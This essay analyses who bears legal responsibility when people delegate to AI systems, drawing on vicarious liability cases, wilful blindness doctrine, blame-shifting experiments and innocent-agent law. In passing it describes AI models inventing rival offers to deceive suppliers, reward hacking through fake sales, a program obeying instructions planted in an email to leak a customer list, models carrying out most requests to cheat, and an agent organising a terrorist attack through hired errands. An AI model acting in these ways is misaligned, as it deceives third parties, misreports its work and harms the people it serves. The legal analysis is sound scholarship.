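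Friendly set limits on this liability. The government would not have had to pay if Lane had burned down the bar where he had been drinking, because a sailor in a bar poses no risk that other drinkers don't. It might also have avoided liability if Lane had recognised Bushey's security guard as his wife's lover and shot him, because the shooting would have arisen from his domestic life rather than his life as a seaman.

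Most American courts still found these limits too loose, and Geistfeld reports that the purpose test remains the majority rule by a wide margin. The main objection, made by the legal scholar Gary Schwartz, is that knife sellers and drug companies don't have to pay for every cut and side effect, even though these harms are characteristic of their businesses. If an enterprise should pay for its characteristic accidents, it is hard to see why it should matter whether an employee did anything wrong.

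Geistfeld proposes borrowing a limit from ordinary negligence law, the risk standard. An employer should pay for an employee's wrong if the job foreseeably raised the risk of it above the level found outside the workplace. In a Utah case from 2023, a patient with chronic pain alleged that a physician's assistant had touched her sexually and threatened to withhold her medication unless she performed sexual acts. The court dismissed her claim against his employer because such acts were not of the general kind he was there to perform. Geistfeld objects that this purpose test leaves out the power the job gave him over her. This seems right. The risk standard also has the merit of holding an employer liable only when an employee has done wrong, so it does not make knife sellers pay for cuts.

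### Frolics, grudges and abuses of trust

English judges were separating the employer's business from the employee's own long before *Bushey*. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a cart knocked down a man crossing Bishopsgate Street in London and broke his leg. The owner's witnesses said that the driver had no work to do in that part of town. Baron Parke told the jury that a master must pay if his servant makes a detour while on the master's business, even against the master's implied commands, but not if the servant was "going on a frolic of his own", a phrase now famous in this area of law. The jury rejected the owner's defence and awarded the injured man £30.

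English courts later held an employer liable when an employee did an authorised job in an improper way. That test works for a careless driver but not for the warden in *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001), who had sexually abused boys in the boarding house he ran. The Court of Appeal rejected the boys' claim because abusing children is not a way, however improper, of looking after them. The House of Lords reversed because the employer had undertaken to care for the boys and had given that task to the warden. The abuse was so closely connected with the task that it was fair to hold the employer liable. According to Geistfeld, the Lords relied on a Canadian decision that had adopted Friendly's approach.

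In 2020, the UK Supreme Court stopped the close-connection test from making employers liable for nearly anything that a job gave someone the chance to do. The case concerned Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, who resented a disciplinary warning. When Morrisons asked him to send its payroll data to its outside auditors, he kept a copy, and some weeks later he published the details of nearly 100,000 employees online. Thousands of them sued, and two courts held Morrisons vicariously liable. The Supreme Court reversed those rulings because Skelton's job was to send the data to the auditors, but he published it to hurt his employer, and the opportunity his job gave him was not enough to make Morrisons liable.

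*Morrisons* and *Lister* are awkward to reconcile. Skelton's motive helped his employer escape liability, but the warden's employer was held liable even though he was not trying to serve it either. The best explanation is that the warden misused authority his employer had given him to protect the people he harmed, while Skelton had no such authority over his colleagues. This difference is not part of the test itself, so a lawyer has to find it by comparing cases.

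In 2023 the Supreme Court restated the law in *BXB*, a claim by a woman whom an elder of her Jehovah's Witnesses congregation had raped. A court now decides first whether the relationship between the defendant and the wrongdoer was one of employment or something akin to it. If it was, the court decides whether the wrong was so closely connected with what the wrongdoer had authority to do that it can fairly be regarded as done in the course of that employment. The elder's position met the first test, although he was unpaid. The claim failed on the second because he had committed the rape at his own home, while he was not carrying out any of an elder's duties, and the court thought he had exploited a close friendship more than his office.

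### Contractors, and agents who appoint agents

Vicarious liability generally does not cover independent contractors, who do the work as a business of their own. So the debt collection agency is vicariously liable for its collector's threats, but the builder who hired the agency is not. The Supreme Court applied the same rule to Barclays Bank on the day it decided *Morrisons*. It held that the bank was not vicariously liable for a self-employed doctor who had allegedly assaulted many of the job applicants he examined for it.

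The usual reason for treating contractors differently is control. Geistfeld points out that the power to end the relationship is not enough, since anyone who hires a contractor has that. An employer can also manage how the work gets done. (Whether it was doing so when the harm occurred is irrelevant. No officer was managing Lane.)

Lawyers call some duties non-delegable, a confusing name because the delegator may hand over the task but remains liable if the contractor does it badly. In *MBank El Paso v. Sanchez* (1992), a bank hired a firm to repossess a car. The owner locked herself inside to stop them, so the firm's men towed the car away at speed with her in it and left her in a locked yard with a loose guard dog. The bank is unlikely to have foreseen this. But the law lets a lender seize goods only if it can do so peacefully, and the Texas Supreme Court held that the bank could not shed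 this duty by hiring someone else. If the builder had been seizing goods under such a power, rather than collecting an ordinary debt, hiring the agency would have protected her much less.

Contractors and agents often pass on part of their work. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* sets out the American rule for this. Suppose a landlord appoints a letting agency, which appoints a local firm to show the flats. If the agency had authority to appoint the local firm, that firm is a sub-agent, and the agency is responsible to the landlord for what it does. In dealings with outsiders, the local firm's acts have the same legal consequences for the landlord as the agency's own acts would. A worker whom a manager hires for a company is not the manager's sub-agent, because both work for the company.

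If AI systems counted as agents, the rule would suit those that start other AI systems. In Mukherjee and Chang's example, CreatorBot would be responsible to the user for its ScraperBots' copying, but this would be useless because CreatorBot has no money. The other half of the rule is more useful because it would count the ScraperBots' acts against the user exactly as it would CreatorBot's own, so a delegator would gain nothing from the extra layer.

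### The program as a zealous employee

The shop owner's program invented rival offers to get lower prices from suppliers. If a human buyer had done this, the shop would have little chance of calling it a frolic under the purpose test, because the buyer would have lied to increase the shop's profit, which was the goal the owner had set. In a Utah decision that Open Casebook reprints, the court included in the scope of employment "methods, even though quite improper ones, of carrying out the objectives of employment". An optimiser searches for methods of carrying out its objective, and some of those it finds will be improper unless its limits exclude them.

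Geistfeld describes overzealous employees as a foreseeable consequence of employing people. Such employees want to please the employer, or at least meet their targets, and some will break rules to do it. The models that lied to simulated suppliers in Andon Labs' test behaved in the same way. Those models, like a program that sets prices, lacked most of the distractions that lead human employees into frolics, such as running errands and visiting friends. *Open Casebook* includes the case of a carpenter who crashed on his way back from depositing his pay cheque. The injured people argued that the errand made him a happier and therefore better worker, but the court rejected this argument.

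Some machine behaviour, such as reward hacking, is harder to classify. Suppose the shop's program raised its recorded profit by entering fake sales. A human salesman who did that for a bonus would arguably be serving himself, and his employer could use that as a defence. The program gets no bonus, and the owner chose the score it raised, so its behaviour still looks more like an employee's misguided attempt to serve his employer than a frolic.

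A hijacked program is closer to Skelton. If a criminal hides instructions in an email and the shop's program follows them and sends out the customer list, that serves only the criminal, so the shop would probably not be liable under the purpose test. Friendly's approach favors liability, because obeying planted instructions is a characteristic hazard of programs that read strangers' emails.

The purpose test is also only one of the four conditions. If the program broke into a supplier's computers to read its price list, it would still be pursuing profit, but it would not be doing the kind of work that a purchasing clerk does, which is another condition. A court that took that condition seriously might find that the most surprising methods fall outside the scope of employment, even though claimants most need the doctrine when such methods cause harm.

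### Why the doctrine may not reach a machine

All of this assumes that the program is enough like an employee for the comparison to have legal effect, which is not true under current law.

One obstacle is that the intermediary must have done wrong. Bushey could recover because Lane had wronged it by tampering with its valves. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, explains that machines bear no duties under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. If a machine causes harm through behaviour it learned for itself, and no human designed or used it carelessly, no one has broken a duty, so the victim bears the loss, as with storm damage.

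The other obstacle is that American agency law classes programs as instruments, and people are not automatically liable for harm they do with an instrument. If a carpenter's hammer slips and hurts someone, the carpenter's liability depends on whether he was careless. A claimant who compares the program to an employee must therefore still prove that the shop owner was negligent, a step that vicarious liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

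If a legislature or court removed both obstacles and declared that a machine can commit a wrong, liability for most accidents would depend on whether the machine had been careless, and nobody has settled what a careful machine is. Ramakrishnan calls this the "baseline problem". A self-driving car might crash half as often as human drivers but one day hit a parked lorry that any human would have seen. The car was careless compared with a reasonable driver at that moment, but more than careful enough if judged on its whole record. If it is compared with other self-driving cars, the same crash might be excusable in 2020 and careless in 2026. Huberman also cites Ryan Abbott's "reasonable robot". Once machines are safer than people at some activity, Abbott would hold people to the machines' standard, to encourage them to hand the activity over.

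The lack of a standard of care for machines is a less serious problem for lies and threats, because the law defines deceit and intimidation without reference to average performance. But deceit requires a speaker who knows the statement is false or does not care whether it is true, and a court would have to decide whether a program can have that state of mind.

A rule that made deployers pay whenever a machine causes harm in the course of its task, even if there was no wrong, would no longer be vicarious liability. It may be good policy, but Schwartz's objection would apply again in full. Geistfeld cites the English scholar Patrick Atiyah, who saw that the argument from characteristic risks leads to abandoning vicarious liability and making businesses strictly liable for all the harm they cause. Someone who wants that result for AI has to explain why a shop should pay for every harm from its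 pricing program but not for every harm from its delivery van.

### Agents without personhood, and the company's own acts

Huberman responds by proposing a new legal category, the "pure legal agent". A machine in this category could legally act for its deployer but would have no rights, duties or property of its own. The human or corporate deployer would be vicariously liable for wrongful harm the machine caused in the course of deployment. To identify wrongful harm, Huberman takes what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the "intentional stance", which means explaining a system's behaviour as if it had beliefs and aims, whether or not it does. A court could then find that the shop's program tried to mislead a supplier without first settling what goes on inside the program.

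Huberman also explains why existing strict liability is a poor substitute for vicarious liability. Courts reserve strict liability for unusual dangers such as wild animals and explosives, whereas self-driving cars should end up safer than the drivers they replace. Vicarious liability doesn't require a dangerous activity, so a company pays for its drivers' careless mistakes even though driving is ordinary.

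The proposal handles personhood well, but personhood seems to matter less than one might expect, because nobody needs to sue the machine, just as Bushey did not need to sue Lane. The proposal handles the baseline problem less well, because it covers only wrongful harm and the intentional stance does not supply a standard of care for accidents.

Deployers could also try to avoid liability by arguing that they had too little control over the system. A deployer that can do little more than switch the system off has roughly the control that a client has over a contractor, which has never been enough for vicarious liability. This argument gets stronger as the deployer leaves more to the optimiser. Accepting it would be perverse, because the shop owner could then reduce her risk of liability by supervising less.

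Ramakrishnan would rather develop the law of negligence than extend vicarious liability, partly because negligence takes better account of a risky activity's benefits to outsiders. One suggested change still draws on the comparison with employees. If a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing, its developer's duty of care should extend to the resulting economic or emotional injury. A supplier that lost money because of an invented offer could then sue without claiming that the program had committed fraud. The claim would be against the developer, however, and based on the developer's own fault.

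Other courts and commentators have avoided deciding the machine's status by treating its output as the company's own. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a passenger whose grandmother had died that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the refund because its policy, set out elsewhere on the website, did not allow later claims. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this a remarkable submission. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot, and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages.

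A German court reasoned similarly in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that Google argued, among other things, that users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities", which is close to Friendly's language about a ship's crew. Schneier puts the error rate at about 10 per cent and calculates that this means 16,000 wrong summaries a second, assuming a summary for every search. Even if the true number is far lower, Google can predict that some summaries will be wrong without knowing which ones, just as a shipowner can predict that some sailors will misbehave when they return from shore leave.

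Schneier's main argument is that a company that has to answer for its human writers and agents, but not for its AI, has an incentive to replace people with software even where the software does worse work. The legal scholar Daniel Harris, whom Geistfeld quotes, defends ordinary vicarious liability in much the same way. If employers were liable only for wrongs they had authorised, a corporation could order all its staff to behave lawfully and then deny responsibility for anyone who did not. A deployer could do this even more easily, by adding a line to the program's instructions that forbids it to break the law.

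That is a strong argument for attributing a machine's acts to the company that uses it, but attribution doesn't establish fault. The tribunal in *Moffatt* held Air Canada liable both because the chatbot's words were the airline's own and because the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It said little about what more the airline should have done. A court can often easily find carelessness when a false statement appears on a company's own website, since the company knew its policy and the chatbot got it wrong. Carelessness is harder to establish when the conduct calls for judgement. A court can treat the postponement of the heart patient's operation by the hospital's scheduling agent as the hospital's own decision, but it still has to decide whether that decision was careless, and whether to compare it with what a good human scheduler would have done or with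 what other scheduling programs do.

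## The copied deep fryer: delegators who choose not to know

An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's act without knowing about it. But many crimes and some civil wrongs require knowledge, which gives a delegator a reason not to find out how the intermediary is doing the job. The leading American decision on this tactic involved a copied deep fryer.

SEB, a French maker of home appliances, obtained an American patent in 1991 on a fryer whose outer surface stayed cool during frying. In 1997 a competitor, Sunbeam, asked a Hong Kong company called Pentalpha to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, without telling him that it had copied SEB's design. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote that the fryer infringed none of the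 patents he had found. Sunbeam sold Pentalpha's fryers under its own brand for less than SEB charged, and SEB began to lose customers.

SEB sued Sunbeam, settled, and then sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent. Pentalpha argued that it had not known about the patent until April 1998, when Sunbeam told it about the first lawsuit. SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha had known earlier, but the jury found for SEB.

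### The two-part test

The case reached the US Supreme Court as *Global-Tech v. SEB* (Global-Tech was Pentalpha's parent company), and the Court decided it in 2011 by eight votes to one. Justice Alito's opinion, which FindLaw reprints, held that a company is liable for inducement only if it knows that the acts it encourages infringe a patent. But wilful blindness can take the place of knowledge if two conditions hold:

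- The defendant believes it highly probable that a certain fact exists.
- The defendant takes deliberate steps to avoid learning whether it does.

The Court wanted a test that was clearly harder to meet than recklessness or negligence. Applied to a manufacturer like Pentalpha, the four states of mind look like this:

| State of mind | What the manufacturer thinks | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Never considers that there may be a patent, though it should | Sells the fryer |
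| Recklessness | Sees a substantial and unjustified risk that there is a patent | Sells the fryer |
| Wilful blindness | Believes that there is very probably a patent | Takes steps not to find out, and sells the fryer |
| Knowledge | Knows that there is a patent | Sells the fryer |

The appeals court had upheld the verdict because Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk that SEB had a patent. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low. A known risk can be much smaller than a high probability, and a company can be indifferent to a risk without trying to stay ignorant of it.

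Pentalpha lost even under the stricter test. Its chief executive, John Sham, was a named inventor on many American patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually carry no US patent markings, yet Pentalpha had chosen a foreign model to copy. The Court gave even more weight to Sham's failure to tell the lawyer about SEB's design, and could see no motive for it except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability". When asked at trial whether the lawyer would have done better if he had known about the design, Sham said only that patent searches are not easy.

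Pentalpha's request for a lawyer's opinion counted against it because the company had delegated the inquiry and withheld the fact the lawyer most needed. Such a request would normally look like taking care.

### The hidden compartment

The doctrine comes from criminal law, where English judges had been using it since about 1860. The best-known American example is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jewell said that a stranger called Ray approached him and a friend in a Tijuana bar, offered to sell them marijuana, and then offered $100 for driving a car to Los Angeles. The friend refused. Jewell looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the boot, where he noticed an empty space but did not investigate it. He then drove to the border. A secret compartment behind the space held 110 pounds of marijuana.

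The trial judge told the jury it could convict Jewell even if he had not known about the drugs, as long as his ignorance was entirely the result of a conscious purpose to avoid the truth. The appeals court upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. It reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge. It also expected drug traffickers to exploit any other rule, since many couriers can truthfully testify that they are not certain what they are carrying.

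The court drew on the *Model Penal Code*, which treats a person as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. Judge Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, pointed out that the jury had heard neither the high-probability requirement nor the exception for actual belief. He imagined a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package. The child may intend to take it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he thinks it very likely to contain drugs.

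Kennedy's two points are now in the Ninth Circuit's own model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*. The defendant must have been aware of a high probability that the fact was true and have deliberately avoided learning the truth. The instruction excludes defendants who believed the fact was false or who were "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". The prosecution need not show that the defendant was trying to prepare a defence. However, a judge may tell the jury that someone who failed to look because they feared for their safety did not deliberately avoid the truth.

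Simons (2022) complains that *Global-Tech* glosses over significant differences between courts. The *Model Penal Code*, for example, does not require deliberate avoidance. This difference could decide a case about a delegator who strongly suspects that the intermediary is breaking the law and carries on. The delegator has knowledge under the code, but is wilfully blind under *Global-Tech* only if they also made some effort to avoid finding out.

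### Whether choosing not to know is as bad as knowing

Kennedy, who had joined the Supreme Court by the time of *Global-Tech*, was the only dissenter. He wrote that wilful blindness is not knowledge, and that judges should not stretch a statute to cover it merely because they find it equally blameworthy. He also doubted that it is always equally blameworthy. A lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying on the witness stand may not be as bad as one who knowingly helps the client to lie, and the answer may depend on why the lawyer preferred not to know.

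The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch has given the most developed defence of the courts' view, though he thinks they apply it too broadly. *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (Sarch 2019) begins with the chief executive of an imaginary company, CarCo, who correctly suspects that its cars emit more carbon dioxide than the law permits and that managers are faking the tests. When his advisers offer to investigate, he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters, never to raise the matter again, and to avoid discussing it with any engineer who might know.

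On Sarch's basic account, someone is wilfully ignorant of a fact if they seriously suspect it and deliberately fail to take reasonably available steps to find out. The *Model Penal Code* is narrower in some cases and may be broader in others. Suppose a traveller thinks there is a 30 or 40 per cent chance that a suitcase contains drugs, and deliberately does not open it. Sarch counts this as wilful ignorance, but the probability is too low for the code to treat it as knowledge. Another traveller thinks the chance is 60 per cent but has no feasible way of checking. The code may treat this as knowledge, whereas Sarch thinks the traveller is only reckless, because they did nothing to preserve their ignorance.

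Sarch claims that only some wilfully ignorant people are as culpable as those who know. Webster (2021), in *How to theorise about the criminal law*, describes the thesis as comparing two people who commit the same crime and differ only in that one knows the incriminating fact and the other is wilfully ignorant of it. On this thesis, they are equally culpable if the ignorant one's failure to find out was a sufficiently culpable breach of a duty to be reasonably informed. *Knowledge by Any Other Name*, a response to Sarch, divides this into two stages. First, the person foresees a risk, knows they could investigate it without undue harm, and decides not to. Then they act recklessly in the face of the same risk. Ferzan, in *Sarch, Alexander. Criminally Ignorant*, a review of Sarch's book, describes the two kinds of fault as adding up to the equivalent of knowledge.

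Critics can question the addition. Ferzan and Larry Alexander have argued elsewhere that a typical wilfully ignorant person is simply reckless, because they take an unjustified risk of doing what is prohibited. Refusing to look may make the recklessness worse, but it is unclear why that should make it exactly as bad as knowing. Two builders might suspect their debt collection agency of threatening people and avoid asking. One would dismiss the agency if she learned that it did, and the other would keep it. The second builder's ignorance makes no difference to what she is willing to do, so it is hard to see why it should reduce her blame. The first seems less bad than someone who knows about the threats and keeps using the agency.

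Sarch has an answer for criminal law, which he thinks does not generally make guilt depend on motives or on what someone would have done in other circumstances. This is a reasonable limit on what courts should punish, but the two builders still differ morally. His duty to be informed does handle the case of Kennedy's lawyers well, because a defence lawyer with good reason not to interrogate a client breaches no duty by remaining ignorant. But his account then depends heavily on how much investigation the duty requires, and people will disagree about that most in unfamiliar activities such as running an optimiser.

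Courts could avoid the dispute by treating wilful blindness as evidence of knowledge. A jury that hears that Pentalpha hid the copying from its lawyer may infer that Pentalpha knew about the patent. Kennedy preferred this approach, and Webster reports Mark Dsouza's argument that the law of England and Wales already works this way. Under this approach, a jury would still acquit anyone who convinced it that they had managed to stay ignorant.

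People can also be morally to blame for ignorance that no criminal court would call wilful. Sarch describes a host who dislikes a guest with a seafood allergy. The dislike unconsciously keeps the host from considering that the salad dressing might contain seafood, so the host serves it without checking. Criminal law would treat this as negligence at most, because the host suspected nothing. A friend who knew about the dislike might reasonably judge the host more harshly.

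### Cheating by leaving the method open

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when they can leave the method to a machine. In their first study, 597 Americans each saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point they reported, whatever the die had shown. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program by writing a rule for each number on the die, choosing one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional, and about half delegated. The share of honest participants was nearly the same in both studies.

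| How the participant reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| In person | About 95% |
| Through a program, by writing rules | About 75% |
| Through a program, by choosing examples | About 50% |
| Through a program, by setting a goal | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think that cheating feels less wrong to someone who turns a dial towards profit than to someone who writes "if the die shows one, report six", because only the rule writer has to spell out the lie. Honesty also dropped among people who wrote rules, which the researchers had not expected. This drop suggests that delegation has some effect even when the delegator specifies the method.

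These participants were not wilfully blind in the legal sense. The program could earn more only by misreporting the rolls, so anyone who asked for profit could work out what it would do. The experiment shows that people request dishonesty more readily when they do not have to describe it, but not that they avoid learning facts. A real business has honest ways to make a profit, so a request for profit there is much weaker evidence of a wish to cheat. The goal-setting figure also depends on a strict definition of cheating, which included any setting short of maximum accuracy.

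In a third study, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI model. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, and the researchers found no evidence that people asked machines for more of it than they asked of humans. A fourth study repeated the design with a task in which people reported earnings and paid a 35 per cent tax to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, humans carried out between about 25 and 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. The machines carried out about 95 per cent in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task. The most effective remedy was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness were less effective.

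A delegator who lets a human choose the means therefore gets a safeguard without asking for one, since the human may refuse. The size of this difference is probably out of date, because newer models have replaced those in the study (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3). The stakes were also tiny, at most 60 cents for ten rolls.

By contrast, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, found that people who delegated to artificial agents cooperated more in a game where a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. The effect of delegation evidently depends on what people are delegating.

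### Letting someone else take the blame

Delegators may also leave a choice to others because they expect to escape blame for it. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured this with students in Zurich. In each group of four, a "dictator" could choose between two ways to divide 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. The fair split gave everyone five points. The unfair split gave nine each to the dictator and a second player, and one each to two receivers. The dictator could also let the second player choose. One of the receivers could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the others.

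In the main version, with 144 participants, dictators who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated and the second player chose the unfair split, the dictator lost only 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. The dictators seem to have anticipated this. Only 17 per cent delegated when receivers could not punish, compared with 56 per cent when they could. Delegating also had the highest expected payoff, at 5.93 points, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When 96 other students played the game for ten rounds, receivers did not become harsher towards dictators who delegated, and more dictators learned to delegate.

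Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a measure under which a player's responsibility is their share of the total rise in the probability of the unfair outcome. Given the choices players made, this probability started at about 39 per cent. Delegating raised it only to 40 per cent, the rate at which second players chose unfairly, and the second player's unfair choice then raised it to 100. So the dictator caused about one of the 61 percentage points, or less than 2 per cent of the responsibility. Receivers punished dictators well above that share, so they blamed them for something the measure leaves out, perhaps for passing up the chance to be fair.

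In another version, with 132 participants, the dictator could delegate to a computerised die, which everyone knew would choose the unfair split 40 per cent of the time. Dictators lost 2.98 points when the die produced the unfair split, more than when they had delegated to a person but less than the 4.64 they lost for choosing it themselves. Delegating to the die therefore reduced their punishment, even though nobody can blame a die. The die is the experiment's closest equivalent to a machine, but delegating to it is easier to excuse than delegating to an optimiser told to raise profit, which, unlike the die, favours the option that pays its user more.

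Oexl (2013) found that an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair splits was still punished more when the dictator delegated the choice than when the dictator chose directly. An intermediary who could only start a random draw was not, so people may be less willing to shift blame onto someone who just presses a button. Blame shifting can also backfire. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame*, a spokesperson announced the dictator's decision, and receivers punished both the dictator and the spokesperson more heavily for unfair decisions when there was room to shift blame.

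These findings describe how observers react, and observers can be wrong about who deserves blame. But the findings do suggest that a delegator who leaves the means open can expect leniency from other people, which is a reason for the law to look closely at what the delegator suspected.

### What a delegator can know about an optimiser

Suppose that a prosecutor charges the shop owner, whose program invented rival offers, with an offence that requires knowledge of those lies.

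On the first day, nobody could have learned which lies the program would tell. The *Model Penal Code* limits its rule on high probability to existing facts. A comment to the Code, which the Ninth Circuit quotes in *Jewell*, excludes the results of a defendant's own conduct because they are still in the future when the defendant acts. Jewell could have found the marijuana by looking harder, since it was already in his car, but the program had not yet written to anyone. Sarch's account gives the same result, since the owner had no reasonably available way to find out.

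However, some facts about the program did exist on the first day. If the model already tended to lie when lying was profitable, the owner might have discovered this with little effort by running it for a simulated month with invented suppliers. A prosecutor would compare that tendency to the hidden compartment. The defence would reply that a tendency to lie is just a prediction about future lies. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger when a test would reliably have produced the lies than when the program lies only in circumstances that no test was likely to reproduce.

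Even then, the owner's guilt depends on why she did not run the test. If it never occurred to her, she was at most negligent. If she saw a serious risk and went ahead without a good reason, she was reckless. If she strongly suspected that the model would lie, and cancelled the test to avoid seeing the result, she is in much the same position as CarCo's chief executive. An owner with the same suspicion who never arranged a test is harder to classify. Sarch requires only a deliberate failure to take reasonable steps, but *Global-Tech* refers to active efforts to avoid knowing, and she could argue that she made none.

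Her position changes once the program is running. After two months the lies are existing facts, with copies in the shop's sent mail, and she could read a sample in an hour. An overseer who signs approvals without reading them is in a similar position, as is a company whose staff leave its monitoring alerts unopened. In each case, a prosecutor must still prove that the defendant strongly suspected the facts and decided not to look.

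The owner is in most danger if she deliberately keeps a fact off the record. For example, a supplier might complain about an offer that does not exist, and she might then switch off the email log and tell her staff not to pass on further complaints. Or she might ask a lawyer to approve her "pricing software" without mentioning that it writes to suppliers, which is very close to what Pentalpha did. In a larger company, the people at the top may not know the facts because others have kept the facts from them. Sarch would attribute knowledge to the company itself if its employees culpably kept their colleagues ignorant.

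Choosing an opaque system is more ambiguous. An owner who picks one because it performs better has not acted to avoid learning the truth. But the Supreme Court treated Pentalpha's choice of a fryer without patent markings as revealing. An owner who already had suspicions and turned down a version that keeps records might have similar trouble explaining her choice.

To be wilfully blind, a person must think it highly probable that the particular fact that makes the conduct criminal exists. Everyone who starts an optimiser knows that it may do something unexpected, but that knowledge alone does not make them wilfully blind to whatever it does. The owner might be 95 per cent sure that the program will surprise her within a year, and think that there is a 5 per cent chance of its lying to suppliers. Most surprises are harmless, so her near-certainty of being surprised is weak evidence that she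 expected a fraud. Mukherjee and Chang similarly conclude that the user's general request to CreatorBot for a report on market trends provides no evidence that the user knew about the copying or was wilfully blind to it.

This makes wilful blindness much narrower than foreseeability in negligence, where a broad category of harm can be enough. If a broad category were also enough for knowledge, anyone who started an optimiser would count as knowing about every crime-like thing it did, and knowledge would no longer differ from recklessness.

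An owner who is almost sure that her program is lying to suppliers does not need to know which supplier it lied to or what it said. All the judges in *Jewell* agreed, similarly, that a smuggler who knows he is carrying a controlled substance need not know which one. Published tests such as Andon Labs' can turn an owner's general unease into a suspicion that her program is lying. But a single test may not show a high probability that the model will lie in her shop, so the fact that she read it is better evidence that she was reckless than that she was wilfully blind.

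A deployer could also restart such a program month after month, aware of the risk each time but never quite deciding to avoid the truth. In *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, Sarch (2017) proposes that people who repeatedly and recklessly let themselves remain ignorant could sometimes count as knowing. He is thinking of lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud, and he offers the principle to fill a gap in existing law. Without it, a deployer who never forms a strong suspicion can be guilty only of offences for which recklessness or negligence is enough, no matter how many months of email they leave unread.

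## The poisoned apple: crimes that depart from the plan

Unlike a deployer who merely leaves emails unread, some delegators have a criminal purpose, but the crime departs from their plan. English judges dealt with this long before software existed, in two cases in which a child died of poison.

In the 1570s John Saunders wanted to kill his wife, and a man named Archer advised him to poison her. Saunders gave her a poisoned apple, but she ate only a little and handed the rest to their daughter. Saunders watched the girl eat it and did not stop her, for fear of giving himself away, and she died. The case note *Rex v Saunders and Archer* records that he was guilty of murdering his daughter, although he had not meant her to have the apple. His wife was innocent because she did not know about the poison. Archer was not guilty of the girl's death because Saunders had committed a different killing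 from the one Archer advised.

In 1840 Catherine Michael wanted her nine-month-old son dead. LexPlug's *People v. Acosta*, a study note on her case despite its title, describes how she gave the baby's nurse about an ounce of laudanum, a poisonous preparation of opium. She said it was medicine and told the nurse to give him a teaspoonful every night. The nurse thought he didn't need medicine and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where another child found it and gave some to the baby, who died. Michael argued that this child had caused the death. According to Legum's *R. v. Michael 173 ER 867*, the court treated the child as an involuntary agent, as though Michael had administered the poison herself.

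Michael was guilty even though the result she intended came about in a way she had not foreseen. Saunders killed his daughter instead of his wife, but Hodder Education's *Transferred malice* explains that his intention to kill his wife supplied the guilty mind for the killing. That principle did not apply to Archer, because his guilt depended on what he had advised. He also had no part in Saunders's decision to let the girl go on eating. So someone who intends a result is still guilty if it happens in an unforeseen way, but someone who only helped is usually not guilty of a result they did not foresee.

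The judges in *Saunders* also said that someone who orders a killing and then expressly forbids it in time is not an accessory if the killer goes ahead anyway, though private regret is not enough. By the same reasoning, a user who sets a program to defraud people and then changes their mind would have to stop the program to avoid responsibility.

### Innocent agents

An innocent agent is someone who is used to commit a crime but is not guilty of it, because they lack the guilty mind or the legal capacity. A court takes four steps to hold the person who used the agent liable.

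1. Someone carries out the physical act, such as giving a baby poison.
2. That person is not guilty, perhaps because they think the poison is medicine, or because they are insane or (in England) under ten.
3. Someone else brought the act about, with the guilty mind that the crime requires.
4. The court treats the act as that second person's own, and convicts them as the principal, the person who commits the crime.

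*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) gives a modern example in which a user gets an AI agent to organise a terrorist attack. The agent hires people through an online jobs platform. One buys fertiliser and another a backpack. Others rent storage space, find out where a big sporting event will take place, or buy tickets to it. Each errand is lawful, and someone who knows about only one of them has no reason to suspect an attack. The people hired are innocent agents, and the user is guilty.

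The third step matters most. The intermediary's innocence allows a court to attribute the act to another person only if that person already had a guilty mind.

### When the partner in crime goes further

If the intermediary is guilty too, the delegator may be an accessory, meaning someone who encourages or assists the person who commits the crime. *R v Jogee* (Hughes and Toulson, 2016), a UK Supreme Court judgment, sets out what the prosecution must prove. The accessory must have encouraged or helped in some way, though this need not have made any difference. They must also have intended to encourage or assist the crime, and have known the existing facts that made it criminal. In *Johnson v Youden* (1950), a builder took £250 in advance and then sold a house for that much more than the law allowed. Two of the solicitors who handled the sale did not know about the extra payment, so the court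 quashed their convictions.

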